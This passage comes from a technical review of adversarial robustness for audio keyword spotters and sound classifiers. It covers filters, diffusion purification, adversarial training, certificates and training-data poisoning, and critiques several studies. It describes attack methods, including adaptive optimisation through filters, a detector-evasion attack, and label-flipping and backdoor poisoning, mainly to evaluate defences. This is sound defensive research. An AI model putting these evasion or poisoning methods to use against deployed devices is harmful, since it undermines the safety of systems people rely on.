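The device multiplies the spectrogram by $M$. A larger $\Phi$ removes more of the sound. The team also discarded frequencies outside the range of the voice, roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, and trained a full speech-transcription system on the filtered audio.

Eisenhofer and colleagues wanted to force attackers to make noise that people notice, and did not expect to stop attacks. They tested this against an attacker who knew the whole system and could add any amount of noise. The attacks still worked, but with an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, and 355 listeners could easily tell the results from ordinary recordings. Very aggressive filtering did stop the attacks, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. Audible noise deters attackers only if somebody is there to hear it and finds it suspicious.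 The birdsong and guitar music in the airborne attacks were audible from the start, and a gunshot sensor on a lamp post has nobody beside it to listen.

### SpotOn on a Raspberry Pi

Nearly all of these tests used transcription or language models on large computers, but Jabbeen and colleagues built their defence, SpotOn, for keyword spotting on small boards. They first looked for a network that resists attack without a filter, and trained eight architectures on ten command words. The attacks on each network included 4,500 clips altered by the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, and about 8,500 altered by a learned attack, in which a trained program uses the beginning of a word to generate noise for the rest of it. The learned attack is more realistic than attacks that need the finished recording.

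Seven of the eight architectures had robust accuracy of only 1 to 17 percent under the genetic attack and 34 to 65 percent under the learned one. The eighth, a transformer, kept 58 percent under the genetic attack and 90 percent under the learned one. Averaging the outputs of the other seven helped little, giving 13 and 67 percent. Jabbeen and colleagues attribute the transformer's robustness to its attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the clip against each other and barely changed under attack.

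The comparison mixes the effects of architecture and size, since the transformer took up 21.8 MB and the other models between 118 KB and 3.8 MB. The transformer also looked robust mainly against attacks that do not use its gradients. Its robust accuracy was only about 10 percent under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses them.

The team therefore added a filter that rebuilds the audio from either a mel spectrogram or LPC coefficients. The table gives robust accuracy for the full transformer and for the smaller version that fits on the boards.

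| Attack | Full: no filter | Full: LPC | Full: mel | Small: no filter | Small: LPC | Small: mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 58.0% | 76.2% | 82.2% | 51.2% | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| Learned | 99.2% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 94.7% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3% | 87.7% | 91.2% | 8.0% | 82.3% | 86.7% |

The mel filter was very effective against the Carlini-Wagner attack and helped against the genetic one. Against the learned attack, it made the transformer perform worse, and neither filter was effective for most of the other architectures. Jabbeen and colleagues report 99.2 percent without the filter in the table but 90 percent elsewhere for the same test. The filtered figure is lower than both. Perhaps the filter's distortion and the attack's noise add up in a network trained on unfiltered speech. The team aimed for 80 percent robust accuracy, but the small transformer with the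 mel filter, the version a product would use, reaches that against only one of the three attacks.

SpotOn barely runs in real time on the Raspberry Pi 4, taking 800 milliseconds to process each second of audio. Shrinking the transformer cut its processing time from 584 to 115 milliseconds per second of audio. The mel filter takes 423 milliseconds and a separate module that detects attackers takes 550, but the modules run in parallel on the Pi's four cores. SpotOn can keep up if it labels one clip a second, but it could not make a decision every 128 milliseconds, as the Samsung keyword spotter does.

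On the SensorTile, which has a Cortex-M4 chip, the small transformer alone takes 5.2 seconds to process one second of audio. Jabbeen and colleagues suggest storing incoming sound in six one-second buffers while the network runs. They put each buffer at 32 KB, so six need 192 KB, but the board has only 128 KB of memory. Buffers also cannot help a device that listens continuously, because it falls further behind every second. The team did not time the filter or the attack detector on this board, so SpotOn is a defence for smart speakers but still only a proposal for watches.

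### An attacker who knows about the filter

Jabbeen and colleagues report no attack computed through the filter, so their results measure SpotOn only against an attacker who does not know the filter is there. They chose mel and LPC filters partly because those had resisted adaptive attacks on transcription. That is a reasonable starting point, but it does not replace testing SpotOn against an adaptive attack.

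An adaptive attacker puts the filter inside the optimisation. If $g$ is the filter and $f$ the classifier, the attacker of a repairing filter minimises $L(f(g(x+\delta)), t)$ in place of $L(f(x+\delta), t)$. Against a flagging filter, the attacker needs the same wrong label with and without filtering, and minimises the sum

$$L\big(f(x+\delta), t\big) + L\big(f(g(x+\delta)), t\big).$$

Resampling and low-pass filtering are linear operations, so an attacker can compute gradients through them directly. To handle quantisation, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator, and to handle added noise, they can average the gradient over many draws, as in attacks on quantised and noisy networks.

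The simple scorer with 16,000 weights of size 0.001 shows why this works so well. If a filter discards every second sample, a perturbation of 0.01 per sample, aligned with the remaining 8,000 weights, shifts the score by 0.08, half as much as before. Random noise of the same size shifts it by about 0.0009, so the computed perturbation is still about 90 times as effective. The attacker can make up the loss by doubling ε. Filters of this kind leave the attacker fewer values to change, but the attacker can still align those changes with the weights, which is what makes the perturbation effective.

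A weak test can easily hide a defence's flaws, as the history of one audio detector shows. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector for speech transcription that needs no filter. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In ordinary speech the two agree, but a perturbation computed for the whole sentence usually stops working when the recording is cut. The team tried several adaptive attacks and reported that the detector resisted them.

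Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the detector. In the original tests, attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. This looked wrong, because an unlimited attacker should always be able to succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech. The new attack was almost the same as one that Yang and colleagues had tried. It altered the recording so that the whole would be transcribed as the attacker's phrase and the first part as the beginning of that phrase. Because the detector could cut the recording at a random point, the attack did this simultaneously for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording. It fooled both the transcriber and the detector every time. Evading the detector raised the median perturbation only from 41 to 46 steps on the 16-bit scale.

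*WaveGuard* includes a fuller test of filters that flag attacks on transcription. It measures the difference between the two transcripts letter by letter and raises an alarm if they differ too much. In the table, guessing would achieve 50 percent accuracy. The last column gives the largest change that the adaptive attack made to any sample to defeat the filter, averaged over recordings. Against the same system without a filter, the attacker needed a change of 81 steps. The times are per recording on a server processor.

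| Filter | Time | Detection accuracy, unaware attacker | Detection accuracy, adaptive attacker limited to 500 steps | Steps needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf filter (softer low-pass and high-pass) | 0.035 s | 99.5% | 50.0% | 92 |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 0.001 s | 98.5% | 50.0% | 215 |
| Resampling to 6 kHz | 0.148 s | 100% | 50.0% | 342 |
| LPC | 0.781 s | 100% | 86.0% | 2,167 |
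| Mel rebuilding | 0.569 s | 100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |

The three filters that need little compute went from nearly perfect to useless. The mel and LPC filters were much harder to defeat, and the noise that defeated them was plainly audible, only 15 to 17 dB below the speech. This is the best evidence for SpotOn's choice of filter.

Mel rebuilding took about a fifth as long as transcription on the server, but on the Raspberry Pi it takes almost four times as long as SpotOn's small transformer. A filter that adds relatively little to the running time of a large speech model can easily take up most of the running time of a keyword spotter.

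### Why a keyword gives a filter less to work with

To get past a filter, an attack on a speech transcriber must produce the whole target phrase, letter by letter, both before and after filtering. *WaveGuard* gives this as the reason why even simple filters forced attackers to add noise, whereas attacks on image classifiers get past such filters easily because an image has only one label. A keyword clip also has only one label, so in this respect a keyword spotter is more like an image classifier than a transcriber.

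Flagging attacks is also less precise with a single word. Two transcripts can differ by a few letters or by all of them, so a developer can choose a threshold between normal variation and attack. Keyword labels either match or they don't, though a device could compare the scores behind them. The detector by Yang and colleagues doesn't work on single words, because the first half of "stop" has no transcript to compare. Jabbeen and colleagues similarly note that a sentence has enough context to recover from local damage, while noise can garble an entire keyword.

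*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five filters on short clips of this kind: two types of smoothing, resampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter. The classifier recognised the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. The attacker knew the defence and used PGD with ε = 0.002, or about 66 levels on the 16-bit scale. After 10 PGD steps, robust accuracy was between 2 and 6 percent with the filters and 3 percent without any. After 100 steps it was 1 percent in every case. The attacker only had to cause some error, so these results are not exactly comparable with those for targeted attacks on transcription. But the filters gave a keyword spotter no useful protection against an informed attacker.

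Wu and colleagues did not include mel or LPC rebuilding. SpotOn tests those filters on keywords against an attacker who is unaware of them, and *WaveGuard* tests them on sentences against an attacker who is aware of them. None of these studies covers the case that matters most for a smart speaker, an adaptive attack on a keyword spotter with a mel filter in front of it. I expect a result between the 1 percent of the simple filters and SpotOn's 87 percent, which is too wide a range to build a product on.

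### Regenerating the clip

Diffusion models offer a stronger kind of repair. Developers train them to turn noise into realistic sound by removing the noise in many small steps. To purify a clip $x$, the device first adds noise on purpose:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}\, z$$

Here $z$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_n$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $n$ grows, so more steps mean more noise and less of the original clip. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise step by step, using what it has learned about real speech. Too few steps leave the perturbation in place, and too many remove the spoken word as well.

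Wu and colleagues call their version AudioPure. Its underlying model can use 200 steps, but AudioPure normally runs three. Against an adaptive attack of 100 PGD steps, it kept 84 percent robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. Adversarial training, covered in the next section, kept 71 percent in the same test. The attack was a serious test because it computed gradients through the whole purification process. Its success levelled off after about 70 steps, and averaging the gradient over more random draws barely helped. On a second keyword collection, with four phrases and a test set of only 100 clips, AudioPure reached 61 percent.

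The table shows how the number of steps affects robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, and how long each one-second clip took to process on a desktop graphics card.

| Budget | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| ε = 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| ε = 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| ε = 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |
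| Time per clip | 0.10 s | 0.55 s | 1.02 s | 1.48 s | 2.68 s |

The developer has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be. Five steps work well across the range of attack strengths, but at ε = 0.05 robust accuracy is zero even with five steps.

The tests used an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card far more powerful than anything in a smart speaker. Even on that card, purifying the input for every decision of the Samsung keyword spotter with three steps would take about 8 seconds of computing per second of sound. Neither Wu and colleagues nor later teams working on audio purification have shown it running on a microcontroller. A device could save most of the work by purifying a clip only after its small classifier detects a keyword. This would help against noise that makes a lock detect "open", but not against music that hides a wake word, because the classifier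 would miss the word and the purifier would never run.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, also tried to purify only suspicious clips, for classifiers that label speech as real or computer-generated. Their system lightly purifies every clip as a test and measures how far the classifier's score moves. If the score moves more than it normally does for harmless clips, the system purifies the original clip much more strongly. Otherwise it uses the original unchanged.

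This gate caught at least 90 percent of attacked clips when the attacker did not know about it. It caught about a third when the attacker did, because the perturbations kept the change in the score just under the threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the classifier accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. For one classifier under the adaptive attack, it was 64 percent without a defence, 25 percent with the gate and 17 percent with plain quantisation. For a second classifier, the gate was the best defence tested, lowering the rate from 23 percent to 13. The attack used only 20 PGD steps on 120 fake clips, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. On a workstation graphics card, an ordinary clip took 8 to 15 seconds to process and an attacked one took 31 to 52.

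A method from speaker verification may need less computation. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a network that learns which noise to add to a clip. One version only adds that noise, skipping the slow removal steps.

### Denying the attacker answers

If a filter cannot stop an informed attacker, the device can try to limit what the attacker learns. A genetic attack sends the device many nearly identical clips. SpotOn computes an acoustic fingerprint of each incoming clip, a compact set of codes describing its distinctive features, and compares it with those of earlier clips. When enough codes match, it withholds the answer. Jabbeen and colleagues tested SpotOn on 100 genetic attacks, which needed 240 queries on average. It caught 99 percent of them, after 5 queries on average.

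Live speech should rarely set off this detector, since the team found no matching codes among legitimate clips. It protects only against attacks that refine one recording on the device. An attacker who has read the weights out of memory needs no queries to the device. The copying attack on 8-bit image networks used 50,000 different inputs, and a similar attack on a sound classifier, using different recordings, would give the detector nothing to match.

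Before the 2019 Super Bowl, Amazon explained how it uses acoustic fingerprints to stop its own commercials from waking Echo speakers. It fingerprints a commercial in advance, and the speaker ignores the wake word when the incoming audio matches. For broadcasts that Amazon has not fingerprinted, its servers look for the same audio arriving from many homes at once. This works because a commercial is a fixed recording. A manufacturer could block a widely shared attack sound in the same way, but an attacker can compute a new one.

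SpotOn also tests giving each device a secret key. Each time frame of the input has 40 MFCC values, and the device shuffles them in an order set by the key, using the same order in every frame. There are 40!, or about $8 \times 10^{47}$, possible orders. The developer trains a separate network for each key, and training one took 26 minutes. An attacker who buys a speaker therefore gets a different network from the one in the victim's house.

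Under the genetic attack, networks with other keys kept 85 to 94 percent robust accuracy, while the network under direct attack kept 55 to 76 percent. The key probably doesn't explain most of that difference, because genetic noise computed on the seven other architectures also left an ordinary, unshuffled transformer with 87 to 94 percent. Carlini-Wagner noise did transfer between keys, leaving the other networks with only 15 to 31 percent. A secret order of features therefore failed against the strongest of the three attacks, even when the attacker had the wrong key.

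## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network and trains it to label the attacked clips correctly. This changes the network itself, whereas a filter placed in front of the network leaves it as easy to fool as before.

### The training loop and its cost

To describe the developer's task, Mądry and colleagues put a minimum in front of the attacker's maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

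Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training clips and their labels. The developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even when every clip has the worst perturbation that ε allows.

Training software can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with PGD. For each batch of keyword clips, it holds the weights fixed and starts every clip's perturbation at a random point within the budget. It then takes $k$ steps, each with a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the sound. It adds the resulting perturbations to the clips, keeps the original labels, and runs one more forward and backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the weights, which it then updates. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch and adversarial training needs $k+1$, so with ten attack steps a three-hour training run takes about 33 hours.

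The developer's computers do the extra computation that adversarial training requires. The finished model has the same layers and number of weights as before, so it runs just as fast on the device, whereas a filter adds work for every clip. In federated learning, however, the devices do the training and would also have to compute the attacks.

Training against FGSM takes less computation, because the attack uses one step and only doubles the work. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* reports results for two large networks trained on close-up recordings and tested on recordings from fixed sensors in the field. Training with ε = 0.1 on the standardised spectrogram raised average precision on unattacked field recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and 0.42 for the other. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey, reports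 a similar benefit for speech, where retraining one model on FGSM examples greatly reduced both false alarms and missed words.

The one-step method was a weak defence. Under ten-step PGD with ε = 0.01, a tenth of the perturbation budget used in training, the bird networks scored 0.10 and 0.15 on a robustness scale where 1 means no loss in performance. With ordinary training, they scored 0.02 and 0.03. At ε = 0.05, every network scored below 0.01. The defence was probably weak because one step approximates the inner maximum poorly, so training never included the perturbations that PGD finds.

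### Keyword spotters small enough for a device

Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *VIC-KD*, tested a stronger form of adversarial training on two keyword spotters with fewer than 81,000 parameters each. They used TRADES, a method that adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, L\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

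The first term rewards correct labels on clean clips. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a clip and its perturbed version, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker used AutoAttack, here a combination of three white-box attacks, with ε = 0.0015, or about 49 levels on the 16-bit scale. The table shows accuracy on twelve classes from Speech Commands for the two small networks and two large speech models.

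| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | TRADES: clean | TRADES: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 94.95% | 2.67% | 93.69% | 79.25% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.43% | 3.09% | 94.70% | 80.33% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.07% | 9.40% | 97.58% | 93.80% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.94% | 6.48% | 97.95% | 94.79% |

Adversarial training took the small networks from almost useless under attack to about 80 percent accuracy, while lowering their clean accuracy by less than two points. They still trailed the large models by about 14 points under attack, though only by 3 or 4 on clean clips. A small network has little spare capacity, and it has to classify slightly altered versions of each clip correctly as well as the clip itself. The large models had also been pretrained on a great deal of other speech, so size may not explain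 the whole gap.

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Plain distillation passed on almost none of the large model's robustness, and the small networks kept only 4 to 7 percent accuracy under attack even when they imitated an adversarially trained model. Guimarães and colleagues gave the small network a perturbed clip and trained it to match the large model's internal representation of the unperturbed version. With this method, XVector, one of the small networks, reached 86.31 percent accuracy under attack and 96.39 percent on clean clips. Part of the gain came from varying the clips with noise, echo and changes of speed, since older distillation methods also improved with these variations. Training took four times as long as with one of those older methods.

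Before shipping such a network, a developer would normally quantise it to 8 bits. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020), which is not about audio, reports that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to quantisation errors. Robust accuracy measured at 32 bits may therefore be higher than robust accuracy on the device. Guimarães and colleagues did not report results for quantised versions.

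Clean accuracy can also fall much further. Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020, *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*) trained six large networks with FGSM on spectrograms of environmental sounds, and recognition accuracy dropped by 7 to 29 percent. Their training loss counted only the attacked clips, whereas TRADES also includes a term for the clean ones. With no limit on the noise, attacks still fooled the networks more than 90 percent of the time, but they needed perturbations about 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before adversarial training.

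### Filters in place of noise

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) based an attack on the uneven frequency response of microphones and rooms. The attacker multiplies the spectrogram values in each frequency band by a gain that stays the same for the whole clip. Each gain starts at 1, which changes nothing, and must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the spectrogram stores magnitudes, ε = 0.1 permits changes of less than 1 dB, and ε = 0.5 permits changes from −6 to +3.5 dB.

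To find the worst filter, Dettmer and colleagues adapted PGD:

$$h_i^{t} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t-1}, y)\big)_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the gain for band $i$, $j$ runs over the clip's $T$ time frames, α is the step size, and $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps each gain within the permitted range. The update sums over frames because each gain applies to all of them. The exact gradient would also weight each frame by its spectrogram value in that band, so a somewhat stronger attack probably exists.

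They attacked PaSST, a transformer, and CNN14, a convolutional network, both already trained on AudioSet, a large general sound collection. They trained each one further, five times per task, to recognise 50 environmental sounds (ESC-50), 35 speech commands, or the instrument playing a musical note (NSynth, with 305,979 notes). During this training, they changed the volume at random and blanked out parts of the spectrogram, a common way to prepare a network for varied recordings.

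Even so, small filters greatly reduced accuracy on all three tasks. The attacker controls only 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with 16,000 for a perturbation of a one-second waveform. The gradient search beat a random search over the same range of filters in every combination of network and task except CNN14 on musical notes. At ε = 1, the attacker can silence the clip by setting every gain to zero, but neither search reliably found that solution. The measured accuracies are therefore upper limits on accuracy against the worst filter.

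Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST adversarially against filters, producing ten models per task with ε from 0.1 to 1.0. They present the results as curves, without exact numbers. Even the models trained with a small ε resisted filters much better than the ordinary ones. Accuracy fell again once the attack's ε exceeded the training ε, and models trained with a larger ε were slightly less accurate on clean clips. Environmental sounds remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because their training set had only 1,200 clips. On the two larger collections, adversarial training took up to ten times as long as ordinary training, which is the increase expected from about nine attack steps per batch.

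An attacker who can edit a recording could use such a filter, but could not easily apply it to a live voice with a loudspeaker, which adds sound to the room and cannot turn down one band of somebody's speech. The study is most useful as a test of unfamiliar hardware. Adversarial training with filters may reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar devices seen in the scene-classification contest, but the team has not yet tried it with filters measured from real microphones.

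### Penalising sensitivity in tiny networks

A developer can also train the network to react less strongly to small changes in its input, without computing attacks. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) applies an early version of this method to a three-layer keyword spotter with 87.0 percent clean accuracy. Penalizing the gradient improved robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy, but the attacks changed the MFCC features directly instead of the sound.

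Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of all the network's outputs:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{k}\sum_{d}\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, $x_d$ is one input value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores can change by at most the largest value of $\|J\|_F$ on the straight line from the clean input to the perturbed one, times the Euclidean norm of the perturbation. In the simple scorer with 16,000 weights of size 0.001, $\|J\|_F$ is 0.126. A change of 0.01 in every sample has a norm of 1.26, so the score can shift by at most 0.16, which is the shift that the aligned perturbation achieved earlier. Halving the weights would halve this shift, but it would also halve the scorer's response to real speech, so the penalty helps only if the network can still separate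 the labels.

*Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023) connects this idea to networks whose weights take only three values. Ternary weights shrink the paper's network of about a million parameters from 4,496 to 410 KB, small enough for a large microcontroller. QKeras, the toolkit used to train it, simulates low-precision rounding during training. The table compares the network with DS-CNN, a standard benchmark keyword spotter, on the words "yes" and "no" and the ten digits.

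| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Ternary network | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

The team added no Jacobian penalty. They argue that QKeras applies one implicitly, because backpropagation multiplies the layers' Jacobians together. But computing these derivatives does not make them small, and backpropagation does this in every network, including their own 32-bit version, which they describe as having no built-in defence. Their other explanation, that rounding noise during training makes the network less sensitive, is more plausible, though they did not test it separately.

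The robust accuracies also look too good. Ayaz and colleagues give ε = 0.6 for FGSM, PGD and the square attack. If ε limits the change to each input value, the attacker can change the input enormously, and a loss of only half a point is hard to believe. If it limits the sum of all changes, as the norm they name for FGSM and PGD implies, the attacks are tiny and the collapse of DS-CNN is strange. DS-CNN's accuracy is also near 15 percent under four very different attacks, which may be due to a fault in how the clips were fed to it during testing.

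*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes how to detect attacks that fail for technical reasons. In its audio example, PGD lowered the accuracy of an undefended four-word keyword spotter from 99 percent to zero. An attack that barely affects a heavily quantized network should raise suspicion of gradient masking, and the obvious check would be to test perturbations transferred from the 32-bit version. Ayaz and colleagues did not report such a test for speech. Researchers disagree about whether heavy quantization protects networks in general. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) cites one group that found some protection in one-bit networks and another that found none against suitably strong attacks.

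A follow-up by Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, gives a lower clean accuracy of 90.55 percent for the 410 KB network, the same as its 32-bit version. The ternary network again did better than DS-CNN under most attacks on speech. However, the team ran the square attack for only ten iterations, compared with 10,000 in a separate image test. The ternary network is a good way to save memory, but its robustness on speech remains unproven.

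### Perturbations outside the training

*Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) describes a pronunciation classifier that was trained on PGD and lost only a little accuracy as PGD perturbations grew. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness to all other gradient-based attacks. That is reasonable for weaker attacks of the same kind and size, but not for a different kind of change, such as filtering. A filter with a gain of 1.1 in every band changes the waveform by a tenth of its amplitude, which is 20 dB below the speech, while noise with ε = 0.0015 is about 36 dB below speech at a level of 0.1. Dettmer and colleagues tested their filter-trained models only against filters.

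Measured robustness also depends on the number of attack steps. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), a speaker-identification model trained on ten-step PGD examples with ε = 0.002 had an accuracy of about 48 percent under a ten-step attack, 45 percent under 20 steps and 43 percent under 100. The decline levels off, which is reassuring, but testing with the same number of steps as in training overstates robustness.

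Attacks through the air are much louder than the noise in these training runs. The half-second birdsong that changed speech commands was only 5 to 10 dB quieter than the speech. A developer could train against such sounds by averaging each attack step over simulated rooms, as attackers do, but this would multiply the computation again. With ten steps and eight rooms per step, each batch would need 81 pairs of forward and backward passes. None of the adversarially trained sound classifiers in this section has been tested against attacks played through a loudspeaker. The noisy low-rank networks described earlier, whose training included FGSM or PGD perturbations, were tested this way, with mixed results.

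### Provable guarantees

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks that a researcher thought of trying. A certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The device adds random noise to many copies of a clip, classifies each copy, and answers with the most common label. If the true share of noisy copies that get this label is at least $p$, and $p$ exceeds one half, the answer cannot change for any perturbation whose total size is below

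$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, $p$ = 0.84 gives a radius $R$ of about σ.

Park and colleagues applied this to keywords and environmental sounds, with 10,000 noisy copies per clip and another 100 to choose the label. At σ = 0.02, the largest noise they tried, 92.1 percent of keyword clips and 65.5 percent of environmental sounds got the correct label with a certificate. But the median certificate for keywords covered only perturbations at least 66 dB below the clip. A perturbation 20 dB below the clip, typical of the attacks described earlier, has about 200 times the amplitude.

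More copies would hardly help. The team scaled every clip to a root-mean-square level of 1, so a one-second clip has a total size of about 126, and a perturbation 20 dB below it has a size of 12.6. Even when all 10,000 copies agree, the statistics only guarantee that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, exactly the median they report. A certificate against a 20 dB perturbation would therefore need σ of about 4. That is noise 12 dB louder than the speech, and no keyword spotter could be expected to work in that much noise.

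The device also has to take the vote every time it classifies a sound, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network alone. Even at the Samsung keyword spotter's speed of 10 milliseconds per decision, classifying 10,000 copies would take 100 seconds. Classifying 100 copies would take one second, and a unanimous vote would give a radius of 1.5σ. Only 12 copies fit into the 128 milliseconds between decisions, and a unanimous vote among them gives a radius of 0.16σ. Adversarial training adds no computation at run time.

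Adding the noise to the log-mel spectrogram raised the certified share of environmental sounds from 65.5 to 68.4 percent, but those guarantees apply to changes in the features rather than to the sound itself. Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, a common step in audio software, lowered the certified share for keywords from 92.3 to 80.1 percent at the smallest σ. The clips had been scaled to a level of 1, so this probably cut off much of the speech itself. The theorem covers only perturbations whose total size is limited. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that smoothing also worked well in practice when the limit applied to each sample, but without a proof.

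Formal verification is done off the device. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) enclose every waveform that an attacker could make from a clip within the budget in a polyhedron. They follow this shape through the spectrogram computation and the network, enlarging it slightly wherever an operation such as the logarithm would bend it. If every point of the final shape has the correct label, no permitted perturbation can succeed. If some points do not, the clip may still be safe, because the enlargement may have added points that no permitted waveform produces.

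The verification covered small recurrent networks for spoken digits and for the 35 Speech Commands words. The digit network had two recurrent layers of 32 units each and 83.6 percent clean accuracy. The perturbations were 70 to 90 dB below the clip's peak, so the largest was about a three-thousandth of the peak. A verified network runs at its normal speed, but each proof covers only one recording that the developer has already checked, so it doesn't apply to new commands from users.

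## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Adversarial training and certificates both rely on the developer's labelled recordings being correct. Data poisoning breaks that assumption, and the model is already compromised when the first device ships.

Suppose an attacker wants a keyword spotter to classify "stop" as "go". In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on training recordings of "stop" to "go". The model learns to confuse the two words, which a tester can detect by checking each word separately. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct. The attacker slightly alters some recordings of "go" so that the model learns to group one particular recording of "stop" with them, while results on other recordings look normal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a short tone, to recordings of several words and labels them all "go". The model still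 learns the words, but it also learns to classify recordings with the tone as "go". Testing doesn't reveal this unless a test clip contains the tone.

### Forty-eight trucks labelled as cars

Street microphones record far more cars than trucks, and Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested how an attacker could exploit this imbalance. The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4 percent were cars and 2.7 percent, or about 260, were trucks. A small convolutional network that sorted log-mel spectrograms into six vehicle types had 87.6 percent clean accuracy. The attacker can edit the label file, as a dishonest annotation company could, and relabels some truck recordings in the training set as "car" without changing the audio.

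The last column of the table gives the attack success rate, the share of unaltered test trucks that the model labelled as cars. Dahme trained three models at each poisoning rate.

| Labels changed | Share of all clips | Share of about 182 training trucks | Total accuracy | Trucks heard as cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
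| 192 | 2% | over 100% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme argues that total accuracy can never reveal such an attack. It is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by class size:

$$A = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of clips in class $c$ and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on that class. If the attack lowers only the accuracy on trucks, from $a$ to $a'$, total accuracy falls by $\pi_{\text{truck}}(a - a')$. This cannot exceed the trucks' share of 2.7 points, and with 95.7 percent of trucks lost it comes to

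$$2.7\% \times 95.7\% \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

The arithmetic is right as long as the attack leaves the other classes alone, but it applies poorly to this experiment. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4 percent, only 3.2 points below the trained network. If the network labelled every car correctly, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. To recognise more, it would have had to mislabel some cars. Dahme does not report how many trucks the clean model labelled correctly.

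The row with 192 changed labels is impossible as described, because the training set had only about 182 trucks. The number is possible if Dahme chose them from all 260 trucks, but then some test trucks would have been mislabeled too.

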